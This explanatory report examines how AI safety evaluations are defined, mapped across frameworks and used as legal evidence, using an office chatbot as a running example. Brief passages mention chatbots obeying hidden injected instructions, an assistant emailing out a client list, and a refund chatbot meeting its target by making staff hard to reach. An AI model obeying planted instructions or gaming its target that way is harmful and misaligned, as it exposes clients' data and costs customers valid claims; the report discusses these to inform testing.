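These are good reasons not to treat an assurance case as a certificate, but they are hardly reasons to send the ten scores alone, because the scores depend on the same assumptions, which would then go unstated. Cost is a more practical objection, since a company that sells the chatbot to a dozen small customers can't afford 200 hours of checking for every release. It could check 300 answers instead of 3,000 and make a weaker claim. If it found no errors, it could say that the failure rate is probably below 1%.

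### Evaluation results as evidence of reasonable care

Evaluation results may also have to convince a judge. In its English summary, the Japan AI Safety Institute reports, as an insight from the expert interviews, that results should be able to "serve as evidence that companies have exercised reasonable due diligence". The institute is more cautious in the Japanese report, where it writes that the results could serve as such evidence if it first improves the tool, because their present use is limited to purposes such as comparing a system before and after a change. The maker therefore shouldn't tell customers that a good score protects it or them from liability.

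Under Article 709 of Japan's Civil Code, a person who intentionally or negligently violates another's rights must pay for the damage. A company that took reasonable care has a defence against a negligence claim, so evidence of testing could matter. According to One Asia Lawyers Group (2026), only one of the 28 articles in Japan's AI law is in substance addressed to companies, and the law contains no penalties, so official guidelines set out what companies should do. When a government study group began work on AI and liability in August 2025, METI, Japan's economy ministry, noted that it was unclear how the AI Guidelines for Business related to liability, and feared that companies would therefore not follow them.

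The group's work led to METI's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (April 2026), which applies existing law to hypothetical accidents and includes a chapter on proof. The ministry explains that courts have decided few cases on who is liable when AI contributes to an accident, and that no view is settled. Its interpretation may influence judges but doesn't bind them.

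The guidance distinguishes AI that assists people from AI that people rely on in place of their own judgement. The lawyers Shirane and Yasuda (2026) give an image generator as an example of the first type and a system that inspects products for visible defects as an example of the second. The Nagoya chatbot probably belongs to the first type if an employee opens the linked page and checks the rule, and comes closer to the second if the personnel office lets the chatbot answer alone. PwC (2026) reads the guidance as giving companies that use AI agents of the second type some indication of how to reduce their liability risk. How staff use the chatbot could therefore matter as much in court as how the maker tested it.

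In the case closest to the chatbot, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his journey. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay compensation, partly because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. A perfect score on 258 general questions would have been weak evidence of such care. Records showing that the airline had tested the chatbot on questions about its own discounts, and corrected the errors, would have been more relevant.

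Newer American cases offer little guidance on testing so far. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that Florida has sued OpenAI and that the chatbot company Character.AI has settled, which leaves no ruling on what testing would have been enough. Texas addresses testing in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. A company can escape liability under the act if it discovers a violation through its own testing, including simulated attacks. It can also do so if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or a comparable framework. But the act prohibits only a short list of practices, such as intentional unlawful discrimination, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so it wouldn't help the AI's maker if the Ohio manufacturer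 sued over wrong answers.

Evidence of care is worth less where liability doesn't depend on fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not negligence. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, so a wrong answer about leave would rarely qualify. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises a similar issue for AI agents in the United States. If reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that an agent harms outsiders, negligence may be the wrong basis for judging the harm.

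Test records can also count against a company. Under the EU directive, a court can order the maker of a product to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. According to its assurance case, the chatbot obeyed 9 of 200 hidden instructions. If a hidden instruction later makes the chatbot mislead an employee, the employee's lawyer can quote that figure to show that the maker knew of the weakness.

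The maker should list each gap, along with what it did about the gap and why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. A cautious legal department might prefer to leave the gaps out, but that would make the document almost useless to customers. It might not help in court either, because hidden instructions are a well-known risk that the maker could have foreseen without a test.

Much of this uncertainty concerns people who have no contract with the maker, such as an employee of the insurer, if their salary leaks. METI wrote its guidance for these cases, and treats negligence and product liability as the default rules where no clear agreement applies. The maker and the insurer, however, can agree in advance that an error rate below 0.5% on a random sample of the insurer's own questions is sufficient. They can also agree on who will check the sample and what happens if the rate is higher.

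## What have shared glossaries, framework mappings and testing standards achieved?

The chatbot maker in Nagoya can agree on an error rate with one insurer by contract. If it has 30 customers in five countries, it has to explain what it means by a leak or a test 30 times. Governments and standards bodies have tried to spare companies this work with glossaries, crosswalks (tables that map one framework's terms or requirements to another's), and standards for testing AI and reporting on it. Most of the glossaries and crosswalks were public well before the Japanese task force complained of unclear concepts in April 2026, so either its members weren't using them or they didn't help enough.

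### The ISO/IEC vocabulary

ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines terms for use in other standards and in communication between people with different backgrounds. ISO/IEC offer it free of charge, which is unusual for a standard.

Its main users seem to be people who write other documents, although apparently nobody has counted the companies that use it. EU and US experts borrowed definitions from a draft of it for their own list of terms. A crosswalk published by NIST describes the agency's AI Risk Management Framework and two later ISO/IEC standards as having "some shared foundations" with it.

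The standard has gaps for a company that evaluates a chatbot. It came out four months before ChatGPT, and its table of contents has no entry for generative AI. Its chapter on trustworthiness has headings for robustness, reliability, resilience, controllability, explainability, predictability, transparency, and bias and fairness, but none for safety or security.

ISO and IEC are filling the first gap with a draft, *Amendment 1* (2025), which covers generative AI. Voting on the draft closed in November 2025, but the European version isn't due until March 2027, according to ISO/IEC. Work on another amendment began in October 2025.

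Even when the vocabulary defines a term, a customer may understand it differently. ISO and IEC call a system autonomous if it can change its own goal or intended use without outside intervention. The EU and US experts define autonomy as a system's "level of independence from human involvement". An office assistant might plan a week of work and send emails without approval, but be unable to change the goal its user gave it. It would be highly autonomous under the EU-US definition but only "automated" under the ISO/IEC one. A supplier that tells an insurer "our assistant is not autonomous" could cite an international standard to support the claim and still mislead the insurer badly.

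The term "AI agent" has the same problem. ISO/IEC 22989 defines an agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals, so a robot vacuum cleaner probably qualifies. Japan AISI requires an agent system to contain at least one large language model, which excludes most robot vacuum cleaners.

### The EU–US list

The Trade and Technology Council, a forum that the EU and the United States set up in 2021, published the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence, First Edition* in 2023. The document covers 65 terms. For most of them, experts set a European definition beside an American one and then wrote a final version.

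Sometimes the two sides agreed by keeping both definitions. For "adversarial machine learning", the European source described an input designed to make a model fail, while the American source described the practice of building algorithms that resist attacks. The final entry combined them, so one term covered both the attack and the defence. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence, Second Edition* (2024) kept only the field of study. But its entry for "trustworthy AI" still lists the EU's three components (lawful, ethical and robust) followed by NIST's seven characteristics. A company that cites the entry has to work out for itself how the two lists fit together.

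The council never aimed to harmonise definitions completely, because it accepted that different laws and cultures may need different ones. It also left out terms that lawmakers were still defining. "AI system", perhaps the term a company needs most when deciding what to evaluate, first appeared in the second edition.

Between the editions, the experts held a four-week consultation and received 34 contributions, which addressed 41 of the 65 original terms. They then amended 24 terms and added 13. The experts read the silence about the 24 terms that drew no comments as evidence of an emerging consensus, but with only 34 contributions, it could just as well mean that nobody's work depended on those terms.

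One of the added terms, "data leakage", could cause trouble in a contract. The list defines it as a training fault in which a model learns from information it should have had to infer, and so does well in tests but badly in use. Most customers who ask about data leakage want to know whether confidential records can get out. If the Nagoya maker answers "we found no data leakage" and cites the transatlantic list, the insurer still won't know whether salary files can get out.

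EU and US officials presented the second edition at a ministerial meeting in April 2024, the council's last before the US administration changed in January 2025. There seems to have been no third. Companies can still cite the list, but probably nobody is maintaining it.

NIST's 2023 glossary, *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, is a spreadsheet of several hundred terms. For many of them, it lists several definitions from different sources without choosing one. This helps a company guess what a customer might mean by a term, but makes the glossary less useful as a reference in a report, because the company also has to state which definition it used.

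### What counts as a test

A company can define every AI term correctly and still leave a customer unsure what it did. In *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) attribute this confusion to three professional communities using the same words differently. AI researchers use "validation" to mean checking a model during development on data reserved for that purpose. Software engineers use it to mean confirming that a product does what its users need. People who work on governance are more concerned with assessing risks and effects on society. When a compliance officer passes on an engineer's report that "we validated the model", the customer may imagine different work from what the engineer did.

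The paper proposes a common set of meanings, which the Nagoya maker could apply like this:

| Term | Proposed meaning | Example for the office chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Assessing against specific criteria, with or without running the system | J-AISI's 258 questions and its 92-item checklist |
| Testing | Running the system on selected cases to see whether it behaves as expected | The 258 questions only |
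| Verification | Confirming that it meets specified requirements | Does the search check permissions, as the design requires? |
| Validation | Confirming that it meets its users' intended uses | Do employees get usable answers about leave? |
| Risk assessment | Identifying possible harms, their likelihood and their consequences | How likely is a leaked salary list, and what would it cost? |
| Impact assessment | Identifying wider and longer-term effects | Do employees stop checking the rules themselves? |

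By these definitions, the maker evaluated its chatbot on 350 items but tested it on only 258. The distinction is useful to a customer, who might otherwise assume that all 350 involved running the chatbot. Xia and colleagues also include risk assessment in the evaluation of a system but not of a model, so a supplier that passes on its developer's "model evaluation" would still need to do a risk assessment.

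The proposal has no entry for "assessment", and its entry for "evaluation" describes it as "the process of assessing", so a reader can't easily separate the two. J-AISI defines evaluation differently, as a judgement on whether a system is appropriate, so a list of measurements without a verdict might not qualify. The paper doesn't test whether teams that adopt the terms understand each other better. A small test would be easy to run. Two departments could each describe the same ten activities, with and without the table, and someone could count the disagreements.

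### Six shared words in five countries

*The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)* (Probasco and Curlee, 2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares national guidance from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. All five countries used the terms "accountability", "explainability", "fairness", "privacy", "security" and "transparency", but not all five used "safety".

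The definitions were broadly similar but differed in detail. On privacy, only the US documents mentioned intellectual property, and only the British ones advised developers to keep as little private information as possible. Not every country explicitly included malicious attacks under security. On explainability, the countries differed over who should receive an explanation and what it should cover.

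Probasco and Curlee did not consider these disagreements serious, but warned that they could become a problem once governments built detailed rules on them. Their example is a 2016 dispute about an algorithm that American courts used in bail and sentencing decisions. The news organisation ProPublica called the algorithm biased, and its maker, Northpointe, disagreed. Some analysts thought the two sides were using different ideas of fairness. Fairness can mean that an algorithm's predictions are equally reliable for each race, or that its errors fall equally on each race. An algorithm generally can't meet both definitions.

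A loan system shows why. Suppose a bank's AI flags applicants who it predicts will miss repayments:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would miss repayments | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged by the AI | 400 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 150 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 75% | 75% |
| Reliable applicants wrongly flagged | 100 of 600 (17%) | 50 of 800 (6%) |

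A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a reliable applicant in group 1 is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the other group. Two regulators who both require "fairness" could therefore reach opposite verdicts on this system.

The comparison is limited because it sets British guidance on a binding data protection law beside voluntary principles and rules for governments' own use of AI. It is also dated, since three of the documents changed substantially or gained new guidance during the research, and Japan published its AI Guidelines for Business six months after the paper appeared. Frameworks can also differ within one country. CSET noted that those of the US Departments of Energy and Defense didn't align well.

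### What the American crosswalks map

Crosswalks are meant to show where differing definitions correspond. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists about a dozen that connect its AI Risk Management Framework to other documents, including Korean and Singaporean guidance, several ISO/IEC standards and a framework from the software industry. Outside organisations wrote some of them, including Microsoft, which supplied the one for ISO/IEC 42001. NIST reviews each submission but warns that a listing doesn't mean either document fully covers the other. The newest entries date from August 2025.

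People who describe crosswalks sometimes promise more. *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework*, from the American think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes one crosswalk as a guide to how adopting one framework can help a company meet the criteria of the other. A company that read only this description could easily overstate its compliance.

Two of the crosswalks deal with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, from April 2024, compares definitions side by side and shows where the Japanese Guidelines had gaps. They didn't define privacy, explainability or validation, and they didn't clearly mention resilience, which in NIST's framework means withstanding unexpected events or failing gracefully. If the Ohio manufacturer asks about resilience, the Nagoya maker can tell from the crosswalk that its work under the Japanese Guidelines probably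 hasn't covered it.

NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, from September 2024, compares 39 topics and is less informative. For 33 of them, the comment is "No differences noted", which, according to a footnote, means only that no major conceptual difference was found. "Secure and Resilient" is one of the 33, although the earlier crosswalk had found no clear mention of resilience on the Japanese side.

That row also seems to contain a mistake. Its main reference is to the eighth principle of the Guidelines, on education and literacy, while the fifth principle, on security, is the main reference for "Risky Emergent Behavior". The row does cite security measures in the appendices, but a reader who followed only the main reference would find material on staff training instead.

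Both crosswalks also map a text that the ministries have since revised three times. According to TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that follows the Guidelines, the 2026 revision reorganised specific terms and the classification of the businesses involved. Changes to terms are especially likely to make a terminology crosswalk out of date.

### What a dot means

J-AISI's summary of its evaluation guide includes a simpler mapping, a grid with the ten original perspectives down the side and five foreign documents across the top: NIST's framework, NIST's generative AI profile, two Singaporean documents and the interim version of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. A dot means that the document contains a description related to that perspective.

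A dot between privacy and NIST's framework would mean only that NIST has written something relevant about privacy. It wouldn't mean that NIST and J-AISI define privacy in the same way or ask for the same test, and there is no page number to help a reader check. A company that passed J-AISI's privacy checks couldn't conclude from the dot that it had also satisfied NIST's.

The grid is also out of date. Japan AISI's July 2026 reissue still uses the 2024 interim edition of the scientific report, although two full editions had followed and the latest had dropped privacy and bias. The grid omits the new perspectives for AI agents. Japan AISI does warn that the mapping may change.

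### How much a match can hide

Suppose two frameworks, A and B, both require "security". A covers data leakage, injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text) and model theft. B covers injection, model theft and recovery after an attack. Someone writing a crosswalk would reasonably mark these as a match, since they share two of three items. But complete evidence for A covers only two of B's three items, so a company that has it may still not know whether it could restore its service after an attack.

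Now add framework C, which covers theft, recovery and the keeping of logs:

| Item | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Yes | No | No |
| Injection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Theft of the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recovery after an attack | No | Yes | Yes |
| Logs | No | No | Yes |

B and C also share two items, so a second crosswalk would mark them as a match too. A and C share only theft, so evidence for A leaves two thirds of C untested, but a company relying on the two crosswalks might assume that this evidence is good for C as well.

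More generally, if two crosswalks connect three frameworks of n items each, and each crosswalk links frameworks that share k items, the first and last frameworks must share at least 2k − n items. Here n is 3 and k is 2, so they must share at least one. If k is half of n or less, they may share none. A dot may rest on a single related passage, so a chain of dots is not reliable evidence that the frameworks at its ends overlap. These fractions also count every item equally, whereas a hospital might care more about recovery than about all the other items combined.

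This happens with real crosswalks. Under GOVERN 1, the first item in NIST's framework, an organisation should have policies, processes and procedures for managing AI risks. NIST (2023) matched it to 17 items in AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, including item 12.1. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches 12.1 to the part of ISO/IEC 42001 on resources such as data and staff. It matches the part on AI policies only to item 12.7, which isn't among the 17. A company that followed these matches from GOVERN 1 through AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001 would therefore miss the part on AI policies.

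The company would do better to use the direct crosswalk that Microsoft supplied to NIST. It maps the part of GOVERN 1 on regular review to ISO's clauses on assessing and treating risks, as a reader would expect. The crosswalk is based on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, so the company should still check the published text, which it has to buy.

Crosswalks could carry more information with little extra work. In 2024 NIST's cybersecurity staff published a mapping method, IR 8477, that lets the writer label each pair as equal, subset or superset, overlapping, or unrelated. In the example above, A and B would be labelled "overlapping", so a company would know to look for the missing third. Neither US–Japan crosswalk uses these labels. Without them, a crosswalk works best as an index. The Nagoya maker can use one to find the passages of NIST's framework that probably concern its chatbot, then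 read them and list what its evidence doesn't cover.

### Standards for testing AI

A testing standard could help where a mapping can't, because two companies that follow the same procedure should at least test in similar ways. The government institutes' joint tests showed that even the way a tester extracts an answer from a model's output can change the score.

ISO and IEC are writing a series on this, numbered 42119, and it is far from complete:

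| Part | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation | Second final draft in February 2026; still on sale as a draft in August |
| 7 | Red teaming (simulated attacks) | Registered in April 2025; still an early work item in August 2026 |
| 8 | Quality of generative AI systems that take in and produce text | Under development; a working group has prepared a draft |

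ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) applies an existing series on software testing to AI. The tester chooses techniques based on the system's risks. One technique in the software series, metamorphic testing, suits chatbots because it works even when nobody has written down the correct answer. For example, the tester asks a chatbot how much parental leave an employee gets, then asks again in different words. If the two answers disagree, at least one is wrong.

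The standard is a technical specification, which ISO and IEC publish when a subject is still developing. The 34-page document costs 159 Swiss francs. That is small compared with the cost of an evaluation, but a small customer also has to buy the document to check a supplier's claim to have followed it. The standard is too new for anyone to know how widely companies will adopt it.

The parts of the ISO/IEC testing series that a chatbot maker needs most are the least advanced. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (2025) will cover how to plan and carry out simulated attacks, and it will have its own definitions for red teaming, so companies will get another glossary. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* covers systems like the Nagoya chatbot and treats safety as part of quality, whereas J-AISI lists data quality under AI safety. A company that follows both could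 put the same test result in a quality report for one customer and a safety report for another, which does no harm as long as the customers know where to look.

### The G7 reporting framework

Reporting standards give companies common headings for describing their work, but don't standardise the tests themselves. In October 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025 and publishes organisations' answers to its seven-part questionnaire. The questions cover how organisations identify and manage risks, how they govern their work, and whether people can tell that content was produced by AI.

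By September 2025, the OECD could compare reports from 20 organisations. In *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?*, it concluded that common practices were slowly emerging, including simulated attacks and using AI tools to examine models. Large technology companies generally had more advanced methods, especially for risks to society as a whole. Watermarks and similar ways of marking AI content were still rare outside some large companies.

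The common questions make such a comparison possible, which is more than most glossaries have achieved. But the 20 organisations volunteered and described their own practices, so they are probably more careful than the average developer. A customer can learn from the answers that two developers both simulate attacks, but not how many attacks each tried or how many succeeded.

Fujitsu, Microsoft, NEC, NTT and Preferred Networks were among the companies that pledged to take part in the first round. Eight months after the launch, all five were members of the J-AISI task force, which later reported that companies find it hard to explain what they evaluate against. The questionnaire covers how a developer manages its AI in general, so it was unlikely to help them answer a customer who asks about one product.

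## Should there be one definition of AI safety?

Glossaries and crosswalks mostly record how the existing definitions differ. Some researchers want the field to settle on one meaning of "AI safety", though they disagree about which one. Others would keep several in use. Most of this debate is about what researchers should study and which experts governments should consult, so its conclusions don't directly apply to a company that has to explain a test report.

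### Any harm from AI

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI systems. By this test, work on biased loan decisions is as much a part of AI safety as work on AI-assisted terrorism. They think many researchers who would agree if asked still treat work on bias and privacy as marginal.

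They use conceptual engineering, which means working out which concept would be best to have, rather than describing how people currently use the word. The best concept depends on its purpose, and they give two. It should explain what unites the research that everyone already calls AI safety, and it should help to reduce harm. A definition can reduce harm only indirectly, by influencing which projects get money and which experts politicians listen to.

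Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject limiting the field to catastrophic risks from future systems. Most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models, and much of it has no special connection to catastrophes. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason: it learned from text containing both. They also think the narrow definition would let developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

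They also reject defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, where work counts only if it uses methods such as hazard identification and risk analysis. That definition would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to harm people, and proposals to license models trained with large amounts of computing power.

A wider field might do less about catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it promised the largest reduction in harm, which they suspect it doesn't. But their reply assumes that someone can compare the reductions in harm. Suppose a funder has to choose between preventing 1,000 wrongful loan refusals a year and lowering the chance of a deadly pandemic by one in a million. The pandemic estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000, which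 might change the choice. A funder that deals only with catastrophes never has to compare these two kinds of harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also partly assume their conclusion, because they imagine the wider field choosing projects purely by how much harm each is likely to prevent, and real funders may not be that good at it.

This definition's main limitation for companies is that it describes a field of research, not a property of a product. An evaluation can be intended to reduce harm even if the chatbot it examines leaks records every day. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also exclude some matters from AI safety, such as justice for people AI has already harmed and transparency valued for its own sake, whereas J-AISI counts transparency as part of AI safety. A company that adopted the "any harm" definition would therefore have no reason to test whether its chatbot explains its answers unless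 it could name a harm that unexplained answers might cause.

### Safety as engineers use the word

Khlaaf wants "safety" to keep its meaning from safety engineering, which is preventing a system from harming its surroundings. In 2023, Khlaaf objected that AI researchers often equate safety with value alignment, meaning that a system's goals and behaviour match human values. In engineering, what people want from a system is called a system requirement, and a system can meet that requirement perfectly and still hurt someone.

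Khlaaf's example is an automated car that needs to make a turn. The system requirement is that the car moves into the appropriate lane. The safety requirement is that it doesn't cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Suppose the car pulls in ahead of a driver doing 50 km/h, who has to slow to 30 km/h. If the driver has four seconds to slow down, the braking is about 1.4 metres per second squared, which is within the limit. If the driver has only two seconds, it is about 2.8, which breaks the safety requirement. The car reaches its lane in both cases, so it would pass a test of whether it does what its designers intended.

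Similarly, a shop might want its chatbot to settle 90% of refund requests without staff. The chatbot could reach this target by making it so hard to contact a person that customers with valid claims give up. It would be doing what the shop wanted, but those customers would lose money. A suitable safety requirement might be that the chatbot never closes a request while the customer still disputes the answer.

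A defender of alignment could reply that human values include not hurting other people, so the car that cut in was never aligned. Khlaaf answers that even if developers include preventing harm in the system's intended values, a complex system can fail in ways they haven't explored, so they still need a separate risk assessment. This seems right for evaluation, whatever one thinks of the word "alignment".

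Khlaaf disagrees with Harding and Kirk-Giannini about engineering, but they all define safety by harm. One of Khlaaf's examples of a hazard is a language model whose biased output harms some groups more than others, so the engineering meaning of safety can include discrimination. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count alignment research as AI safety if it aims to reduce harm, while Khlaaf says alignment isn't a subset of safety. A company can accept both views by treating alignment research as part of the field of AI safety without treating a good alignment score as proof that its product is safe.

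Khlaaf also separates safety from security, defining safety as protecting the surroundings from the system and security as protecting the system from its surroundings. Lin and colleagues instead separate the two by intent. Under Khlaaf's definitions, an office assistant that obeys a hidden instruction and emails out a client list fails at security because someone manipulated it, and at safety because it exposed the clients' information.

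### Several traditions side by side

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues for an "epistemically inclusive and pluralistic" conception of AI safety, open to people with different methods and motives. It argues that equating AI safety with existential risk excludes researchers who approach safety differently, misleads the public about what the field does, and may lead people who doubt such risks to resist safety measures in general.

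One literature review covered 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, chosen from nearly 2,800 search results, and sorted them by the type of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, such as wrongly labelled examples. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems and included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

These proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so they were bound to find many on robustness to noisy data, although they dropped papers with no stated safety motive. They didn't search for "fairness", "bias" or "privacy". They also excluded online forums and most preprints, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, and ended their search in November 2023. Their review still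 shows that many engineers were working on AI safety without referring to human extinction.

Pluralism is easier to defend for research than for products. If every tradition's definition of safety is legitimate, a supplier can choose the one its chatbot already satisfies. A pluralist could reasonably answer that the supplier must say which definition it chose and why that definition suits the product.

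Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the safety and ethics traditions are. They counted safety and ethics keywords in 6,442 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety. Of these papers, 2,874 had only safety keywords, 2,959 had only ethics keywords and 609 had both. They then labelled the researchers in the same way and found that 83.1% of the links between co-authors joined two people from the same camp. If people picked co-authors at random, the figure for two groups of roughly equal size would be about 50%.

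The 83.1% may overstate the gap. The network covers 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them had a mixture of safety and ethics keywords. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within their own group. These figures fit together exactly if there are only two groups. Of every 1,000 links involving a safety researcher, 735 are internal and 265 lead to ethics. Those 265 make up 31.8% of the ethics researchers' links, which leaves 568 internal ones. The overall share of internal links is then

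(735 + 568) / (735 + 568 + 265) = 83.1%

The calculation therefore seems to hide authors who work on both subjects, either by leaving them out or by assigning each of them to one side.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps, and concluded that contact depends on a few individuals. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration has little to do with the split between safety and ethics.

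Because the labels come from keywords, the study partly measures vocabulary. Roytburg and Miller point out that ethics researchers who write about transparency and safety researchers who write about interpretability are both trying to understand opaque models. The study could therefore put two papers on that problem in different camps just because they use different words. It also doesn't measure whether the separation between the camps has led to more harm, so pluralists can see the separation as specialisation and their opponents can see it as waste.

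Roytburg and Miller suggest shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while treating groups fairly. They also say the divide has reached policy, citing the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which they say largely neglects bias. That edition did cover bias, but the 2026 edition dropped it, so their criticism is more accurate now.

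### A standard taxonomy

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) include a standard taxonomy among 18 priorities for the field of AI security. The taxonomy would clarify what "AI security" means and how it relates to terms such as safety, control and alignment. They suggest a regularly updated glossary of competing definitions, surveys of how different groups use the terms, and tests of whether new definitions help people understand each other.

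The taxonomy came ninth in their list of the most cost-effective priorities and didn't make the ten most important. To produce the rankings, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of proposed projects from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the existing efforts with the same aim. They then calculated

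cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The taxonomy scored 15.2 for importance, while the top project, a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI, scored 46.9. The taxonomy's cost-effectiveness score of 0.51 originally put it tenth, but it moved up when the researchers left out an auditing proposal that was already on the importance list.

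The conversion gives experts who rate a project highly a lot of influence. If ten experts all rate a project 4, it scores 10. If nine rate it 3 and one rates it 5, it scores 10.9, even though its average rating is only 3.2. Cost-effectiveness also depends on how many existing efforts the researchers count. If they had found three glossaries when there were really seven, correcting the count would halve the taxonomy's cost-effectiveness. The ranking suggests that a small group of experts considered a taxonomy cheap and useful but not especially important.

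Several of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests and audits. They disclose that Irregular could benefit from some of the recommendations, including new security standards. It is less obvious how the company would benefit from a glossary.

### The case against uniformity

Gekker and colleagues advise terminology projects to "avoid premature standardization" because it can suppress useful differences in approach. They also say some disputes about words reflect real disagreements, which a glossary should document rather than try to remove.

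The Japan AI Safety Institute similarly warns in the task force's full report that uniform standardisation could make evaluation less effective. The warning directly follows a list of companies' requests, which includes standard evaluation methods and processes. The institute doesn't explain why standardisation would have this effect, but a fixed list of attacks would have the same weakness as J-AISI's public questions. Developers could train their models to pass it, and attackers would write new attacks.

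In its English summary, the Japan AI Safety Institute lists a possible alternative to judge safety by basic principles, without relying on particular prompts or attack methods. For the office assistant, the principle could be that it takes instructions only from its user, and testers would invent new attacks each time. Such a test would be harder to game, but it would also be harder to compare scores from two laboratories.

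These warnings apply mainly to fixed tests and to definitions imposed too early. They are much weaker objections to two companies agreeing on what counts as a leaked record.

### Definition, vocabulary or pass mark?

People who ask for unification may want a shared definition of AI safety, a shared vocabulary for types of harm, or a shared pass mark. Suppose the Nagoya chatbot maker and its Dutch insurance customer could have only one of these:

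| They share only | What happens |
|---|---|
| A definition: AI safety means preventing harm from AI | The insurer asks about "data leakage", meaning stolen files. The maker answers about a fault in training. |
| A vocabulary: both have the same name for "an employee sees a file they may not open" | The maker reports no such cases in 1,000 attempts. It files the result under security and the insurer files it under safety, but both know what it means. |
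| A pass mark: at least 99% on privacy | The maker tested whether the chatbot repeats names from a conversation. The insurer was thinking of medical records. |

The vocabulary helps most in explaining evaluations, if its terms are specific enough. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's benchmark comparison, tests that all had a category called "privacy" agreed poorly on which models were safest. A useful entry for "privacy" would therefore specify who learns what about whom.

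The company still needs a definition, because a list of tests can't show that it covers enough, but the customer doesn't have to agree with that definition. The company could start from Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, consider every kind of harm, and give a reason for each one it doesn't test for. The Nagoya maker might write that it didn't test for help with weapons because the model's developer had done so, and attach the developer's report. The customer could then challenge that reason without first debating the meaning of "safety". The two sides do need the same definition when an obligation depends on the word itself. If a contract requires only "an AI safety evaluation", for example, they should write the definition into the contract.

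A pass mark is also necessary, but different products rarely need the same one. An error rate of 0.5% might be acceptable in answers about parental leave, but hardly in answers about doses of medicine. A common pass mark makes more sense for faults that are unacceptable in any product, such as showing one patient's records to another. The companies would still have to agree on a definition of the fault before applying the pass mark.

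Even choosing a vocabulary can mean taking sides. A standard that defined "unfair" as unequal error rates would settle the dispute about the American sentencing algorithm in favour of its critics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that safety research generally assumes that an outcome is harmful and can be measured, and that work questioning those assumptions often lies outside the field. A shared vocabulary could avoid taking sides by listing unequal error rates and unequally reliable predictions as separate harms. A bank could then report both figures, and its regulator would have to say which it cares about.
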